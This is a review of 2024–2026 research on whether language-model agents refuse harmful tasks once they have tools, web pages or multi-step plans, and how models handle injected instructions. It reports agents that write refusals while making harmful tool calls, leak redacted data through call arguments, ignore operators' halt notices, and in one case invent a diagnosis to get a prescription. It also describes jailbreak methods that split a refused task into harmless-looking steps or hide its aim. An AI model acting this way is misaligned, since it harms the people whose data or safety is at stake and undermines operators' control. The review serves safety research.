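This calculation assumes that the two effects are independent and that the model did not also start refusing harmless tasks. Even if both assumptions hold, the calculation doesn't explain why the model refused more often. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect something other than safety training triggered the extra refusals.

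The effect of a given amount of padding also depended on its position. Performance declined more slowly when the padding came before the task, which left the instructions close to the point where the model began to act.

GPT-5 refused steadily with up to 150,000 tokens of padding, the most it could handle in this test. But the researchers used a stricter refusal judge for GPT-5 than for the other three models, and they could not rule out that the companies serving the models had added safety filters. Comparing each model with itself at different lengths is therefore safer than ranking the four against each other.

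## Does a model that refuses in words also refuse in its tool calls?

Models often make harmful tool calls for requests that they refuse in chat, and sometimes they write a refusal and make the call in the same turn. Training a model only on written refusals can still reduce its harmful tool calls, so the two behaviours are connected.

A model refuses in text by writing a refusal, but when it has tools, it also has to avoid making the harmful call. A model that had learned only to write refusals would look safe in chat but still make harmful tool calls.

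### From chatbot to browser agent

In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in chat also refuse them when operating a web browser. They gave eight models from 2024 100 harmful tasks, each in a chat version and a browser version, without jailbreaks. GPT-4o complied with 12% of the chat versions and attempted 74% of the browser versions. The other browser agents attempted between 10% (Llama 3.1 405B) and 67% (GPT-4 Turbo).

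Agents read much more text than chatbots do, including web pages and records of their own earlier actions. To check whether length explained the gap, Kumar and colleagues put about 25,000 tokens of a Wikipedia page in front of each chat request. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro complied more often, so a long input alone doesn't explain the gap in the other models.

However, the requests changed too. A chat request for a plan could become a browser task to send the plan by email, and 53 of the 100 tasks involved series of actions that are usually harmless individually. The agents based on o1, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 refused most tasks that called for harmful text. Most of their failures to refuse came from the tasks made up of individually harmless actions. We would expect this if refusal were tied to writing text, but the models may also have failed to detect the harm in the series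 as a whole.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that refusal training mostly uses short contexts and probably includes few browser tasks. This is a version of the state-bound hypothesis, but they did not retrain a model to test it. They also noticed that some agents apologised, declined the task and then carried on with it.

### Refusing and acting in the same run

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how often models refuse a harmful request in words but still carry it out through tool calls. In February 2026 they tested three American models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast) and three Chinese ones (DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5) in six regulated domains: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each domain had four or five mock tools, which returned invented records containing fake personal data. Each domain also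 had seven harmful scenarios, two of which used no jailbreak technique.

Every scenario ran under three system messages. The neutral one told the model to use the tools to help the user. The safety-reinforced one also told it to check whether each action was authorised and, if a request seemed to break privacy rules, to explain its refusal instead of calling a tool. The tool-encouraging one told the model to call tools first and proactively.

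A program then checked each run for forbidden calls. In four domains, any call to a tool described as holding sensitive data was forbidden. In pharmaceuticals and infrastructure, the program also checked the arguments, so a model could query a summary of side effects but not patient records. The written reply counted as safe if it contained a refusal and none of the fake personal data. A run counted as a mismatch if the final reply was safe but the model had attempted at least one forbidden call.

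Under the safety-reinforced message, Cartagena and Teixeira found 219 mismatches in roughly 4,500 runs, or about 5%. All six models had some. The model attempted one forbidden call in 167 of the mismatches and two in the other 52. Legal scenarios accounted for 108 of the 219.

Mismatches look much more common when counted as a share of written refusals. Under the tool-encouraging message, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 final replies, and 211 of those runs (79.3%) included a forbidden call, compared with 7.2% for Claude. Under the safety-reinforced message, the share ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek.

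Some of these mismatches may be late refusals. The final reply comes after the tool calls, so a model could look up the records, see what they contained and then decline to share them. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this, but argue that the query is already a violation. That is reasonable for judging deployed agents, but a model that declines only after seeing the records did not make the call *despite* refusing. They also observed that GPT-5.2 sometimes replaced sensitive values with "[REDACTED]" in its text while putting the real values, such as social security numbers, into the arguments of a tool call, which is harder to explain as a late refusal.

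Cartagena and Teixeira propose that models write text and choose tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training mostly changed the writing. The separation can't be complete, because the safety-reinforced message reduced forbidden calls in every model. The share of runs without a forbidden call rose from 31% to 73% in GPT-5.2 and from 80% to 95% in Claude.

It is also unclear why Claude did better than the other models. With the neutral message, it called no tools in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. In runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude mostly avoids tools instead of following the policy better. But a model refuses a harmful task by not making the call, so excluding runs without calls also excludes many successful refusals. Measuring how often each model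 calls tools for legitimate requests would better show whether it simply avoids them.

Nawal and colleagues found mismatches between written refusals and tool calls without using any jailbreaks. The seven open models they tested, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, made 1,274 web-retrieval calls for harmful requests, and 33.6% of these came with a written refusal in the same turn. The share ranged from none of Mistral 7B's 23 calls to 46.6% of Mistral Nemo's 266. Because the refusal and the call were in the same turn, it is harder to argue that the model decided to refuse only after reading the page.

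A much larger test, *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026), found a lower rate. It gave 30 models unethical workplace requests, such as filtering out female job applicants, in 194,400 trials. In 8.57% of the trials where a model made a substantive tool call, the model refused or raised an ethical objection but also made a harmful call. This figure is approximate, because in a small human check about a third of the cases that the judge model put in this category did not belong there. The two rates also come from different models, requests and definitions, so neither is a general rate for language models.

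### Requests that the model refuses in chat

The experiments on mismatches always gave the model tools, so they don't show what it would have done in chat. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) built groups of three prompts with the same aim: an ordinary chat request without tools, a request with tools under normal conditions, and a request with tools and added pressure or jailbreak-style framing. The full set had 2,304 harmful and harmless prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law.

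Twenty fixed rules decided whether a call was unsafe. A call could break a rule by requesting protected data, leaving out a required authorisation or sending private information to an unapproved recipient, for example. The main measure was conditioned divergence, the share of requests refused in chat whose tool-enabled version led to an unsafe call:

$$\Delta_m = \frac{\left|\{t \in T_R : \text{unsafe}_m(t)\}\right|}{|T_R|}.$$

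Here $T_R$ is the set of harmful triples whose chat version the model refused, and $m$ is the tool mode, either normal or high-pressure. Requests that the model answered in chat don't count, so a model can't get a high score just by refusing very little.

Each model was tested on 384 harmful triples. Qwen3-14B refused 289 of the chat versions (75.3%), but 150 of those 289 requests (51.9%) led to an unsafe call in the normal tool mode. The paper also gives the total rate of unsafe calls, so we can work out how many of the requests that each model did *not* refuse in chat led to an unsafe call.

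| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls among these | Not refused in chat | Unsafe calls among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 289 | 150 (52%) | 95 | 59 (62%) |
| Mistral 7B | 167 | 48 (29%) | 217 | 88 (41%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 292 | 67 (23%) | 92 | 44 (48%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 243 | 32 (13%) | 141 | 34 (24%) |
| Command R 7B | 256 | 25 (10%) | 128 | 18 (14%) |

In all five models, refusal carried over only partly from chat to tool calls. If it had carried over fully, there would be almost no unsafe calls among the requests refused in chat, and without any carryover the two percentages for each model would probably be about the same. Llama was about half as likely to make an unsafe call if it had refused the chat version, while for Qwen the chat refusal made little difference.

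Part of the apparent safety in Command R's 10% comes from the model using tools less. It called tools for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. It called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

The high-pressure mode raised divergence from 52% to 66% in Qwen and from 29% to 35% in Mistral, but did not raise it in the other three models. The system message often had a larger effect than pressure in the prompt. Compared with a neutral message, explicit safety instructions lowered divergence from 25% to 3% in Gemma and from 63% to 39% in Qwen.

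The wording of the prompts changed along with the tools, so the design is not fully matched. The chat prompts didn't mention tools, while the tool-enabled prompts asked the model to use particular ones. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the remaining failures to the tools alone.

Some of the chat refusals may also have come from a lack of tools rather than from safety training. One chat prompt asked the model to pull a student's full academic history and email it, which a chatbot without tools can't do. Llama replied only that it couldn't fulfil the request, whereas Gemma cited ethics and its own principles. If some refusals were about ability, there is no reason to expect them to continue once the model has the right tool, and conditioned divergence would overstate the failure of safety training.

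*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) kept its prompts identical with and without tools, but it has the same problem. The study told models not to transfer more than $1,000 at a time and not to split payments to get around the limit. Without tools, Llama 3.1 70B never wrote anything that broke these rules. With tools, it attempted or made forbidden transfers in 63% of ordinary cases and in 85% of cases where the prompt presented the transfer as an internal adjustment. Mistral 7B did so in none of the ordinary cases and 76% of the adjustment cases. But a chatbot with no access to the account can't make the transfer, whether or not it quotes the limit. The study also tested whether models obey a rule in the prompt, which is different from refusing a request because it is harmful.

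### Separating the tools from the wording

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of tools. They kept the text of each harmful task unchanged and varied only the system message, the available tools and an instruction added at the end. The tasks came from AgentHarm, the benchmark that Hadeliya and colleagues used with padded contexts. The table gives the average refusal rate of eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

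| Condition | Average refusal rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 92% | 73–100% |
| System message for an agent, no tools | 94% | 81–99% |
| Tools visible, model told to answer in words | 69% | 40–85% |
| Tools visible, model told to act | 53% | 10–79% |

Describing the model as an agent had little effect on how often it refused. Refusals fell when the model could see the tools, even though an added instruction still asked it to answer in words. The system message in this condition also told the model to make tool calls, which contradicted that instruction. When Rodríguez and colleagues removed the contradiction, the average refusal rate was 77%, still well below the rate in chat. The drop in refusals between ordinary chat and acting with tools ranged from 15.5 percentage points in Gemma 4 12B to 84.4 in Llama 3.1 8B.

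This makes it much less likely that the gap comes only from rewording the request. However, the scoring method changed when the tools were added. A judge model read the replies in the two conditions without tools, and a program looked for calls to the harmful functions in the others. The program may have counted some calls as compliance that a judge reading the whole reply would not have, so some of the fall from 94% to 69% could come from the scoring. The further fall to 53% doesn't have this problem, because the program scored both conditions.

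### The refusal signal inside the model

Gupta and colleagues also used the chat prompts to compute the refusal direction, the pattern in a model's activations that goes with refusing. They then measured its strength just before the model began its reply. It was significantly weaker when tools were available in four of the five models (all but Llama).

A weaker refusal signal predicted unsafe tool calls in all five models, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case has a weaker refusal signal than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction.

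To test whether the weaker refusal signal caused the unsafe calls, Gupta and colleagues set the strength of the refusal direction on each tool-enabled prompt to its value on the matching chat prompt. This prevented 13 to 34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, which had made few of them. In most of these cases, the model made no tool call. Only 3 to 9% of the unsafe calls became safe ones, and 80 to 96% of the calls the models still made were unsafe.

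Gupta and colleagues treat this as a limitation, because the direction affects whether the model acts more than how safely it acts. But making no call is normally the right response to a harmful request, so suppressing calls is a problem only if the model also stops doing legitimate work. When they strengthened the signal on all prompts, a mild increase cut Mistral's unsafe calls from 27% to 17% of harmful requests without reducing its use of tools for harmless ones. The increase needed to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed about 90% of harmless calls.

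These results may understate the role of refusal in tool calls, because the direction was a poor measure of refusal in some models. Removing it should make a model refuse less, but Qwen and Gemma refused more chat requests without it. Llama's results are also hard to interpret, since its rate of unsafe calls before any intervention was 29% in the main test and between 45% and 61% in the internal experiments.

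Rodríguez and colleagues found that a simple classifier could read a request's harmfulness from a model's activations in both chat and tool use. But at the same measured level of harmfulness, the models were less likely to refuse with tools, as if refusal required a stronger harm signal. The neurons that contributed most to that signal also differed between chat and tool use. In all seven models where they tested this, switching off the neurons most important in one setting weakened the signal in that setting more than switching off those most important in the other.

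So harmfulness does affect whether a model calls a tool, but less strongly than it affects whether the model refuses in chat. Nawal and colleagues found a similar result using 147 harmful requests. They neutralised the topic, the requested action and the specific details, separately and together, by replacing or removing them. The models called the retrieval tool for 49% of the original requests and 86% of the versions with all three neutralised. Neutralising the action raised the call rate by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the details. These edits changed the wording as well as the meaning, so the models may have reacted partly to particular words.

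They also steered the models along a refusal direction computed without tools. Compared with steering in a random direction, this cut harmful calls by 71 points in Mistral Nemo, 33 in Hermes 3 and 6 in Llama 3.1 8B, but raised them by 12 in Qwen2.5 7B. The test could not detect an effect in the other three models. They chose the steering strength separately for each model, so the effect sizes are not comparable. Written refusal and tool use evidently share some mechanisms in some models.

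### Training on written refusals alone

Nawal and colleagues' retraining experiment is a more direct test, because it changed only what the models had learned about writing. The researchers trained the models on 80 written refusals and 80 harmless answers, without any tools, then gave them new harmful requests with the retrieval tool available. The table shows the results for all seven models, with page summaries as the harmless requests.

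| Model | Harmful requests with a call, before | After | Harmless requests with a call, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3% | 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 84.5% | 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 89.9% | 28.4% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% | 28.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Harmful tool calls fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 points in the first three models, which still used the tool for nearly all harmless requests. If the models had learned to refuse only in text, these calls would not have fallen, whereas if refusal applied equally to text and tool calls, they would have dropped close to zero, provided that the models now refused nearly everything harmful in text. The results lie between these two predictions, so they are evidence of partial transfer.

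A rough measure of how partial is $w$, the reach of safety training in the earlier mixture model. If the extra training made a model refuse every harmful request in writing, the share of harmful calls that it removed equals the $w$ of that training for tool calls. This gives

$$w = \frac{70.3 - 50.7}{70.3} \approx 0.28$$

for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.65 for Hermes 3 and 0.68 for Mistral Nemo. If the models still answered some harmful requests in writing, the true values would be higher.

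The results for the other four models are hard to interpret. Granite and Mistral 7B stopped calling the tool for anything, so their zero harmful calls don't show that they recognised harm. Qwen began to repeat tool-call tokens. Llama 3.2 3B made far fewer harmful calls but also almost a fifth fewer harmless ones, so the cause of the reduction is unclear.

Nawal and colleagues call the experiment a pilot, and it is a weak basis for any general estimate. They used one training recipe and one random seed per model. A different seed would change chance features of training, such as the order of the examples, and could have changed the result. With 296 test requests, sampling error on each fall is at most about 8 points, but this excludes variation between training runs. That variation could be large, because the same recipe broke three of the seven models outright. A more reliable test would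 repeat the training with several seeds and adjust the recipe until every model still used tools normally.

It also needs a control that trains on harmless examples alone. All 160 training examples ended in written text, which could have made the models slightly less inclined to use tools in general. This might reduce tool calls on harmful requests, which the models were already less inclined to make, without affecting easy summaries. The high rate of harmless calls in the three successful models makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

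Fewer tool calls don't always mean less harm. Before the extra training, Mistral 7B called the tool for only 7.8% of harmful requests, but it gave a harmful answer from its own knowledge in 64.5% of the cases where it made no call. Overall, 67.2% of its responses were harmful, a higher share than for four of the six other models. Measuring only its tool calls would have missed most of that harm, just as measuring only written refusals misses other models' harmful calls.

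## Does an agent still refuse once a task is under way?

Some agents still refuse after starting a task, and a few refuse many more tasks at that stage than at the first step. Most of the others decide whether to refuse when they receive the request and hardly ever change course, even when the signs of harm build up as they work. Reading a web page on the topic of a harmful request makes an agent less likely to refuse, even when the page contains no instructions to the model.

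An agent can refuse at three different moments, and a later refusal may leave some harm behind.

| Moment | What a refusal looks like | Harm that may already exist |
|---|---|---|
| At the request | The agent declines before taking any action | None |
| In the middle of the plan | It stops, leaves the other steps undone and explains why | Messages sent, goods ordered or accounts changed |
| After a tool result | It declines to use or pass on what the tool returned | The lookup itself, if the data were private |

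### Refusals that come late

*SAFEARENA* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) gave web agents harmful tasks on realistic copies of sites such as a forum and an online shop. Human raters separated immediate refusals from delayed ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 18.8% of the tasks immediately and another 45.1% after starting them. Qwen-2-VL 72B refused none immediately and 0.7% later. A test of only the first step would have missed most of Claude's refusals.

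*It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer models that operate a phone by reading its screen and tapping. It used three tests. The first recorded only the agent's opening action from the home screen. The second replayed screenshots from a correct run and ended as soon as the agent's action differed from the recorded one. In the third, agents worked on a real phone while a person had to approve each action and usually blocked the final harmful one.

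| Model | Refused at the first step (1,381 tasks) | Refused during the replay (144 tasks) | Refused on the phone (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.9% | 38.2% | 76% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 7.5% | 8.3% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4% | 4.9% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.9% | 15.3% | Not tested |
| AutoGLM-Phone (open) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 8B (open) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the phone test, the change of state made the commercial agents safer, while the open agents never refused. The replay test shows almost no rise in refusals, but it probably missed many late ones. More than half of GPT-5.4's replays ended in a failure other than a refusal, so in those replays the model never saw the later screens. Fifty tasks appeared in both tests. For those tasks, Sun and colleagues' agreement figures imply about 34 refusals in the replay and 55 on the phone, across five agents, so the choice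 of tasks doesn't explain the difference.

However, the phone figures count a refusal at any step, including the first. If each task had three independent steps, each with the first-step refusal rate, the overall refusal rates would be 76% for GPT-5.4, 21% for Seed and 13% for Gemini, almost exactly the observed rates. Most phone tasks need more than three steps, so the agents were probably less likely to refuse at each later step than at the first. Part of that difference is a selection effect, because the tasks an agent refuses most readily have already been refused at the first step. A long task seems to help by giving the agent more chances to refuse.

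Not every missed refusal behind these low rates is a serious failure, because the tasks came from Chinese regulations and included flaunting wealth online as well as fraud and threats. Some failures were serious, though. In separate trials, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all bought combinations of dangerous products without refusing at any step. When one product required a prescription, Claude invented a diagnosis and got the prescription from an online doctor, which the user had not asked it to do.

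### Harm hidden inside a longer job

A user can also hide the purpose of a task, so that the harm becomes clear only as the work proceeds. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, built 375 harmful tasks with three levels of concealment and three lengths of tool sequence, plus 60 harmless ones. The agents worked with 53 simulated tools. Besides refusals, the researchers measured a harm progression score, the share of a task's harmful steps that the agent carried out:

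$$\text{HPS} = \frac{\sum_k e_k h_k}{\sum_k h_k}.$$

Here $h_k$ is 1 if step $k$ is harmful and $e_k$ is 1 if the agent executed it. An agent that executes one of four harmful steps and then stops scores 0.25.

Refusals fell as concealment increased, for nearly every model and task length. Longer tasks had no consistent effect. Some models refused more of the longest tasks, which Ma and colleagues attribute to planning failures that looked like refusals. The timing of refusals varied much more between models.

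| Model | Refused before acting | Refused after starting | Harm progression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 57.1% | 0.137 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 38.7% | 40.0% | 0.132 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 72.3% | 2.1% | 0.242 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 50.9% | 5.6% | 0.300 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.9% | 1.6% | 0.557 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 26.1% | 1.1% | 0.689 |

About three quarters of GPT-5's refusals came after it had started work, usually early enough to limit the harm. Even if all the harm it did had occurred in runs it later refused, those runs would have an average score of at most 0.24 (0.137/0.571). It refused only 8.3% of the harmless tasks, so it was not simply giving up on difficult ones.

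Ma and colleagues conclude that checking for harm during the work best predicts a low harm score. The evidence is thin, since only two models, both from the same family, did much checking. Qwen3-235B Instruct also kept its score fairly low by refusing at the outset.

When the researchers told the agents which tool to use at each step, refusals rose from 39.5% to 78.1% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 27.2% to 70.1% in Qwen3-235B Thinking. They explain the increase by saying that planning competes with safety. But naming the tool also tells the model something about where the task is heading, which could make the harm easier to recognise.

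In the web-agent study, Tur and colleagues had a person give Claude 3.5 Sonnet the 49 tasks it had refused, one innocuous-looking step at a time, so that the overall aim was hidden. It carried out all 49, after an average of 1.26 attempts each.

### The writing stage of a research agent

A deep-research agent plans a series of searches, reads the results and writes a long report. By the time it writes, its context may contain everything that makes the request dangerous, and refusing at that point could still prevent most of the harm. *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with WebThinker, an open-source agent in which one model, here QwQ-32B, fills several roles, such as planner, web explorer and writing assistant. On 313 harmful requests, 7% of responses contained no refusal phrase in ordinary chat, compared with 49% in the agent.

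The researchers then trained two linear probes (classifiers) on the model's activations. One distinguished refusals from other replies with 89% accuracy, and the other distinguished harmful from harmless material with 91% accuracy. The harmfulness probe's output was roughly neutral during web exploration and fluctuated near the boundary between harmful and harmless for the research assistant. At the writing stage, it was consistently on the harmful side, but the refusal probe still indicated that the model would not refuse.

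This looks like the gap other researchers found in chat between recognising harm and refusing it. But the probe was trained on harmful questions and answers, so it would probably flag a draft full of harmful text whether or not the model used that information in any decision.

Chen and colleagues tested a defence that applied the harmfulness probe at every stage and stopped the agent after six warnings. It cut the share of requests answered from 42% to 5%, so the warnings must have come before the report was finished. This casts doubt on their further claim that harm accumulates in steps too small to detect. They did not test how often the defence would stop harmless research.

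In the study, subtracting the refusal signal's direction from the model's activations raised the attack success rate from 8% to 32%. This confirms that the direction influences refusal, but it doesn't show that assigning a role weakens refusal through that direction. Strengthening the signal at the writing stage would be a better test. The 8% baseline is also puzzling, because the study elsewhere reports 42% for the same agent, model and requests.

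### Assigned function or missing training?

Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the assigned role, which they think makes the model treat a harmful request as professional work. Describing a role in the prompt had only a small effect. QwQ-32B complied with 9.9% of the harmful questions when asked directly and 13 to 22% when a role description was added. When each role received its own subtask derived from the question, compliance rose to between 51% and 76%. But the subtasks were worded differently from the questions, so the surface content changed along with the role's function.

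Adding components one at a time gave a similar result. Compliance rose from 16% with a role description to 19% with web access added, 23% with long examples added as well, and 42% in the full agent. The largest increase came with the division into steps, which changes both what the model has to do and what it can see.

The phone study controls the wording better. Sun and colleagues kept the system message, screenshot and task the same and asked the model either to carry out the task or to judge whether it was harmful. GPT-5.4 identified 96.5% of 144 harmful tasks, Qwen3.5-Plus 93.1% and GUI-Owl 68.8%. On the larger set of tasks, they refused at the first step 37.9%, 2.2% and 0% of the time, respectively. In the two open models examined internally, neurons associated with harmful questions were also much less active when the model had to act than when it had to judge. Asking whether a task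 is harmful is a strong hint, though, so these figures don't show that the models would notice the harm unprompted.

Refusal therefore depends partly on what the model has to do, but missing training could still be the underlying cause, since the state-bound hypothesis predicts the same weakening. Sun and colleagues suggest missing training as one explanation, and also that later fine-tuning on phone tasks may have eroded refusals the model had already learned. GUI-Owl still had some ability to refuse. When they amplified its safety-related neurons, refusals rose from zero to 65%, while success on ordinary phone tasks fell only from 61% to 58%.

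Results from the two versions of Qwen3-235B also point to training as the explanation. Given the same tasks and tools, the Instruct version refused 74.4% of harmful tasks and the Thinking version refused 27.2%. Both had the same assigned function, so that can't explain the difference, although the Thinking version's written reasoning may have contributed. Missing or eroded training seems the more likely explanation overall, but none of these studies retrained a model on refusals placed in the middle of a task. If such training restored refusal at the writing stage while the roles stayed the same, it would show that a model can be trained to refuse despite its assigned function.

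### After a harmless page comes back

Ordinary pages can weaken refusal even when they contain no planted instructions. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested each of five small or older models without retrieval, with Wikipedia search and with open web search. On one set of harmful requests, Wikipedia access reduced refusals from 90% to 62% in Qwen2.5 3B, from 86% to 57% in Mistral 7B and from 75% to 68% in GPT-4o-mini.

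In Llama 3.2 3B, a single retrieved document caused most of the drop in refusals. Four rounds of search with up to ten documents each lowered refusals only slightly further, and more accurate search did not lower them any more. Yu and colleagues suggest that retrieved text shifts the model from judging a request to summarising information. Alternatively, the agent's instructions to search and answer may compete with its safety training. Their design can't separate these explanations, because the agents received the instructions and the documents together.

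Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, came closer by controlling which page the model read and when. They paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real, unmodified web pages and tested eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| What the model received | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
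| The request alone | 1.80 |
| A relevant page in the prompt, then the request | 2.47 |
| A relevant page fetched in an earlier turn, then the request | 2.44 |
| The request, then a relevant page fetched | 2.66 |
| The request, then an off-topic page fetched | 1.72 |

The share of replies scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7% with the request alone to 47.1% when the model fetched a relevant page after the request. Even pages that warned against the harmful activity raised the average score, from 1.80 to 2.25. The harmful details in these replies were often absent from the page, and masking the page's topic words brought refusals back. This suggests that reading about a topic makes the model more likely to use what it already knows about it. Off-topic pages caused no increase, so fetching a page isn't enough by itself. However, a model told to answer from an irrelevant page may reply that the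 page doesn't help, which would score as safe even though the model hadn't refused the request.

About three quarters of the 0.86-point rise remained when the model fetched the page in an earlier, harmless turn. Nawal and colleagues attribute the other quarter to a commitment bias, in which a model is less likely to refuse a harmful request once it has acted on it. Adding a harmless turn before the request accounted for only about a third of the improvement from fetching the page earlier.

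The order of the text could also explain these scores. In both conditions that scored near 2.45, the request came after the page, right before the reply, while in the highest-scoring condition the page came between the request and the reply. The model may have been less influenced by the request when it was further back.

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) supports this possibility in agents that process images as well as text. Repeating the original request and image after the last tool result made refusal more likely in every model tested. Failures to refuse were also close to zero in runs without tool calls and rose with each additional call. This trend is weaker evidence because a model that refuses immediately makes no tool calls, so the easiest refusals fall in the group without calls.

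The effects were much smaller in some commercial models. Warning pages raised harmfulness by 0.07 to 0.09 points in GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but by 0.39 and 0.61 in two Gemini models. In DeepSeek-V3, fetching the page before the request made the replies more harmful, the opposite of what a commitment bias would produce.

### Telling an agent to stop

If an agent doesn't refuse on its own, an operator may want to interrupt it. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested this with harmless checks on a server. In one experiment, a login notice on the server prohibited automated access. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each withdrew in all 20 trials, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11.

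In another, a notice to halt arrived after the agent's first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not stop in any of 40 trials. When the notice appeared in a command's output, they never mentioned it. When it arrived as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it in all 20 trials but still ran about 2.5 more commands on average, often finishing the job before mentioning the halt. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials when the notice appeared in the command output.

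The instruction hierarchy trains models to ignore commands in tool output, so the trials with a message in the conversation are the clearer failure. But the authority of the message's source can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini always obeyed the server's notice at login and never obeyed one in the middle of the task. This suggests that task phase matters, although the wording of the notices and the tasks also differed.

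On a separate simulated task, six models stopped in only 28 of 120 trials. Gemini accounted for 20 of those stops, and no other model stopped in more than 5 of its 20 trials. The samples are small and most of the models are older. A model that never stopped in 20 trials could still have a true stopping rate of up to 17%. A program outside the model, which ended the run whenever the halt notice appeared, worked in all 120 trials because it didn't rely on the model to stop.

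## Do models resist injected instructions by source or by familiar patterns?

Models seem to resist injected instructions mostly by recognising text that looks like an attack. They partly track where text comes from, but text that imitates a trusted role can override this tracking. Frontier models from 2026 resist nearly all the attacks in their developers' tests, but several of them follow a well-disguised instruction in a tool result about as often as the same instruction from the user.

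A model's response to an injected instruction should depend on the role it appears in, unlike its refusal of harmful requests. The matched test therefore moves the same instruction to another role and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Teaching a model whom to obey

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that models of the time often gave a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's instructions. They described how to train a model to prioritise instructions by their source.

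The training data included lower-ranking instructions that were compatible with higher-ranking ones and others that conflicted with them. For the compatible cases, the researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into separate instructions, spread these across the roles, and trained the model to answer the full request. When instructions conflicted, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one, or to refuse if it couldn't continue otherwise. For web browsing, they used reinforcement learning to train a second model to plant instructions in search results that would mislead the first. They then trained the first model to give its original answer anyway.

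The researchers applied this method to GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared the result with a version fine-tuned similarly but without the hierarchy examples. Resistance to attacks improved by up to 63% in the main tests and by up to 34% on attacks left out of training, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser. General ability held up, but the model refused more harmless requests in two tests designed to provoke such refusals. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the model had internalised the hierarchy, though they expected powerful attacks to keep working.

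These tests can't establish that conclusion, because the planted instructions in the injection tests both sounded like attacks and came from a low-ranking role. A model could pass by recognising either the source or the wording. The jailbreak results suggest that models rely on wording. The researchers put the jailbreaks in the system message, which has the highest authority, so learning only to defer to trusted sources would not have made a model better at resisting them.

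### The same override in two roles

In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested the two explanations by moving an instruction between roles. They first fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data built following Wallace and colleagues' method. In each of 50 test scenarios, a system message set up an assistant, such as one for general financial tips, and told it to decline certain requests. The user then made one of those requests. They also added a sentence telling the model to ignore its constraints, either at the end of the system message or in the user's message. The table shows how often the model refused.

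| Model | Override in the user message | Override in the system message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 before this tuning | 100% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 after this tuning | 99.8% | 99.2% |

A model that resists instructions based on their source should refuse when the user tries to lift the constraint, and answer much more often when the developer lifts it. Moving the override to the system message lowered refusals by 26 points before the tuning, but by only 0.6 points afterwards. The tuned model became less sensitive to role, and seems to have learned to refuse whenever an override appeared.

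The experiment has some weaknesses. A system message that sets a rule and then cancels it contradicts itself, so refusing isn't clearly wrong. The untuned model already refused every time the override came from the user, so tuning could not raise the refusal rate there. Wang and colleagues also reproduced the method with their own training data, so the result may not apply to the model that OpenAI trained.

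### Shortcuts that pass for role learning

Wang and colleagues next removed attacks from the training data, so any resistance the model gained could not come from memorising them. Each of the roughly 2,300 training examples had a task in the system message and a user message that could be read as either input for the task or a separate request. In one example, the task was to predict whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical. The user's message was "What if humans could live forever?", and the correct reply was "Hypothetical".

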